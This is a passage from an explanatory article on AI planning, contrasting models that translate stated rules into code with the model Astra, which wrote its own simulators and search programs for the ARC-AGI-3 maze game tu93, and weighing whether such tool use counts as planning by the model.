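With *r* = 2.5%, the rule is absent from a sample of five games 88% of the time and from a sample of 100 games 8% of the time. However, more recordings did not solve the problem in Aguilar Martín's experiments. The GPT-5.4 models tested could turn a stated rule into code but did not infer the missing rule from examples, even when the examples showed it. He calls this "translation, not inference". GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at games without being given any rules, so the failure to infer rules is probably a limit of those models or that setup rather than of language models in general.

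### Astra's solvers for a maze

Astra has also written simulators and search programs without being given a game's rules. ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness called PRO-LONG, with a sandbox where it could execute code. As a simple form of memory, the harness logs every observation, action and outcome, and the model searches the log with code (*PRO-LONG*, 2026).

The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find its way around. It then added combat rules in `combat_solver.py` and patrol movements in `patrol_solver.py`. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

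In Lehrach and colleagues' system, people supplied the rules, the tests and the search algorithm, and Gemini filled in the simulator. In tu93, Astra had to work out the rules and the goal by playing, decide what the programs should represent, write the search, and find the errors in its simulator. Astra's check was weaker than VAL's because it could expose an error only after the game contradicted a prediction.

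### Did Astra plan?

The argument for calling this planning is that Astra supplied every part of the method. Most researchers would call it planning if Astra had worked through the same search in its intermediate text, and it seems odd not to do so because a program carried out the steps. A person who writes a program that finds a way through a maze has solved the maze. Writing a solver can also show a more general understanding than writing one route, because the solver has to work from other positions too.

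The argument against crediting the model with planning is that the programs compared the alternatives and the network did not. Lehrach and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote simulators that supported strong play, but played worse when it chose the moves itself. Crediting Gemini with the stronger play would hide this weakness. Search algorithms are also standard textbook material, so a model that writes one may be recalling a planning algorithm instead of a plan. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against confusing "acting" with "planning", since the ability to call a tool does not ensure that the resulting actions will reach the goal. ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

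One way to judge whether a result shows that the model can plan is to ask whether a model that cannot look ahead could have produced it. With translation to PDDL it could, because the planner does all the looking ahead, so a high score is not evidence that the model can plan. In the propose-and-check loop, such a model would have to produce a whole valid plan by recall or luck, which becomes less likely as plans get longer. Tree of Thoughts falls in between, because its search works only if the model's ratings reflect some foresight.

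In tu93, such a model might have written a maze solver from memory. It is much harder to see how it could have broken an unexplained game into navigation, combat and patrols, built a program for each, and arranged to catch its own errors. Astra did this, which is a kind of planning, but it planned how to solve the game and used its programs to work out the moves.

Astra solved nearly all of the semi-private games without being able to run code, so its solvers were not essential to its success on the benchmark as a whole. Other systems also suggest that explicit simulators are optional. NVIDIA reports that its AVO agent reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that it learned by interacting directly with the games, without a special layer for building a simulator. Rodionov (2026) notes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that his earlier agent combined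 a written simulator with regular simplification and exact checks against past play, so its results could not show which of these helped. To measure what Astra's solvers added, researchers could run it twice on the same games with the same log, once allowing it to execute search programs and once allowing it only to look things up.
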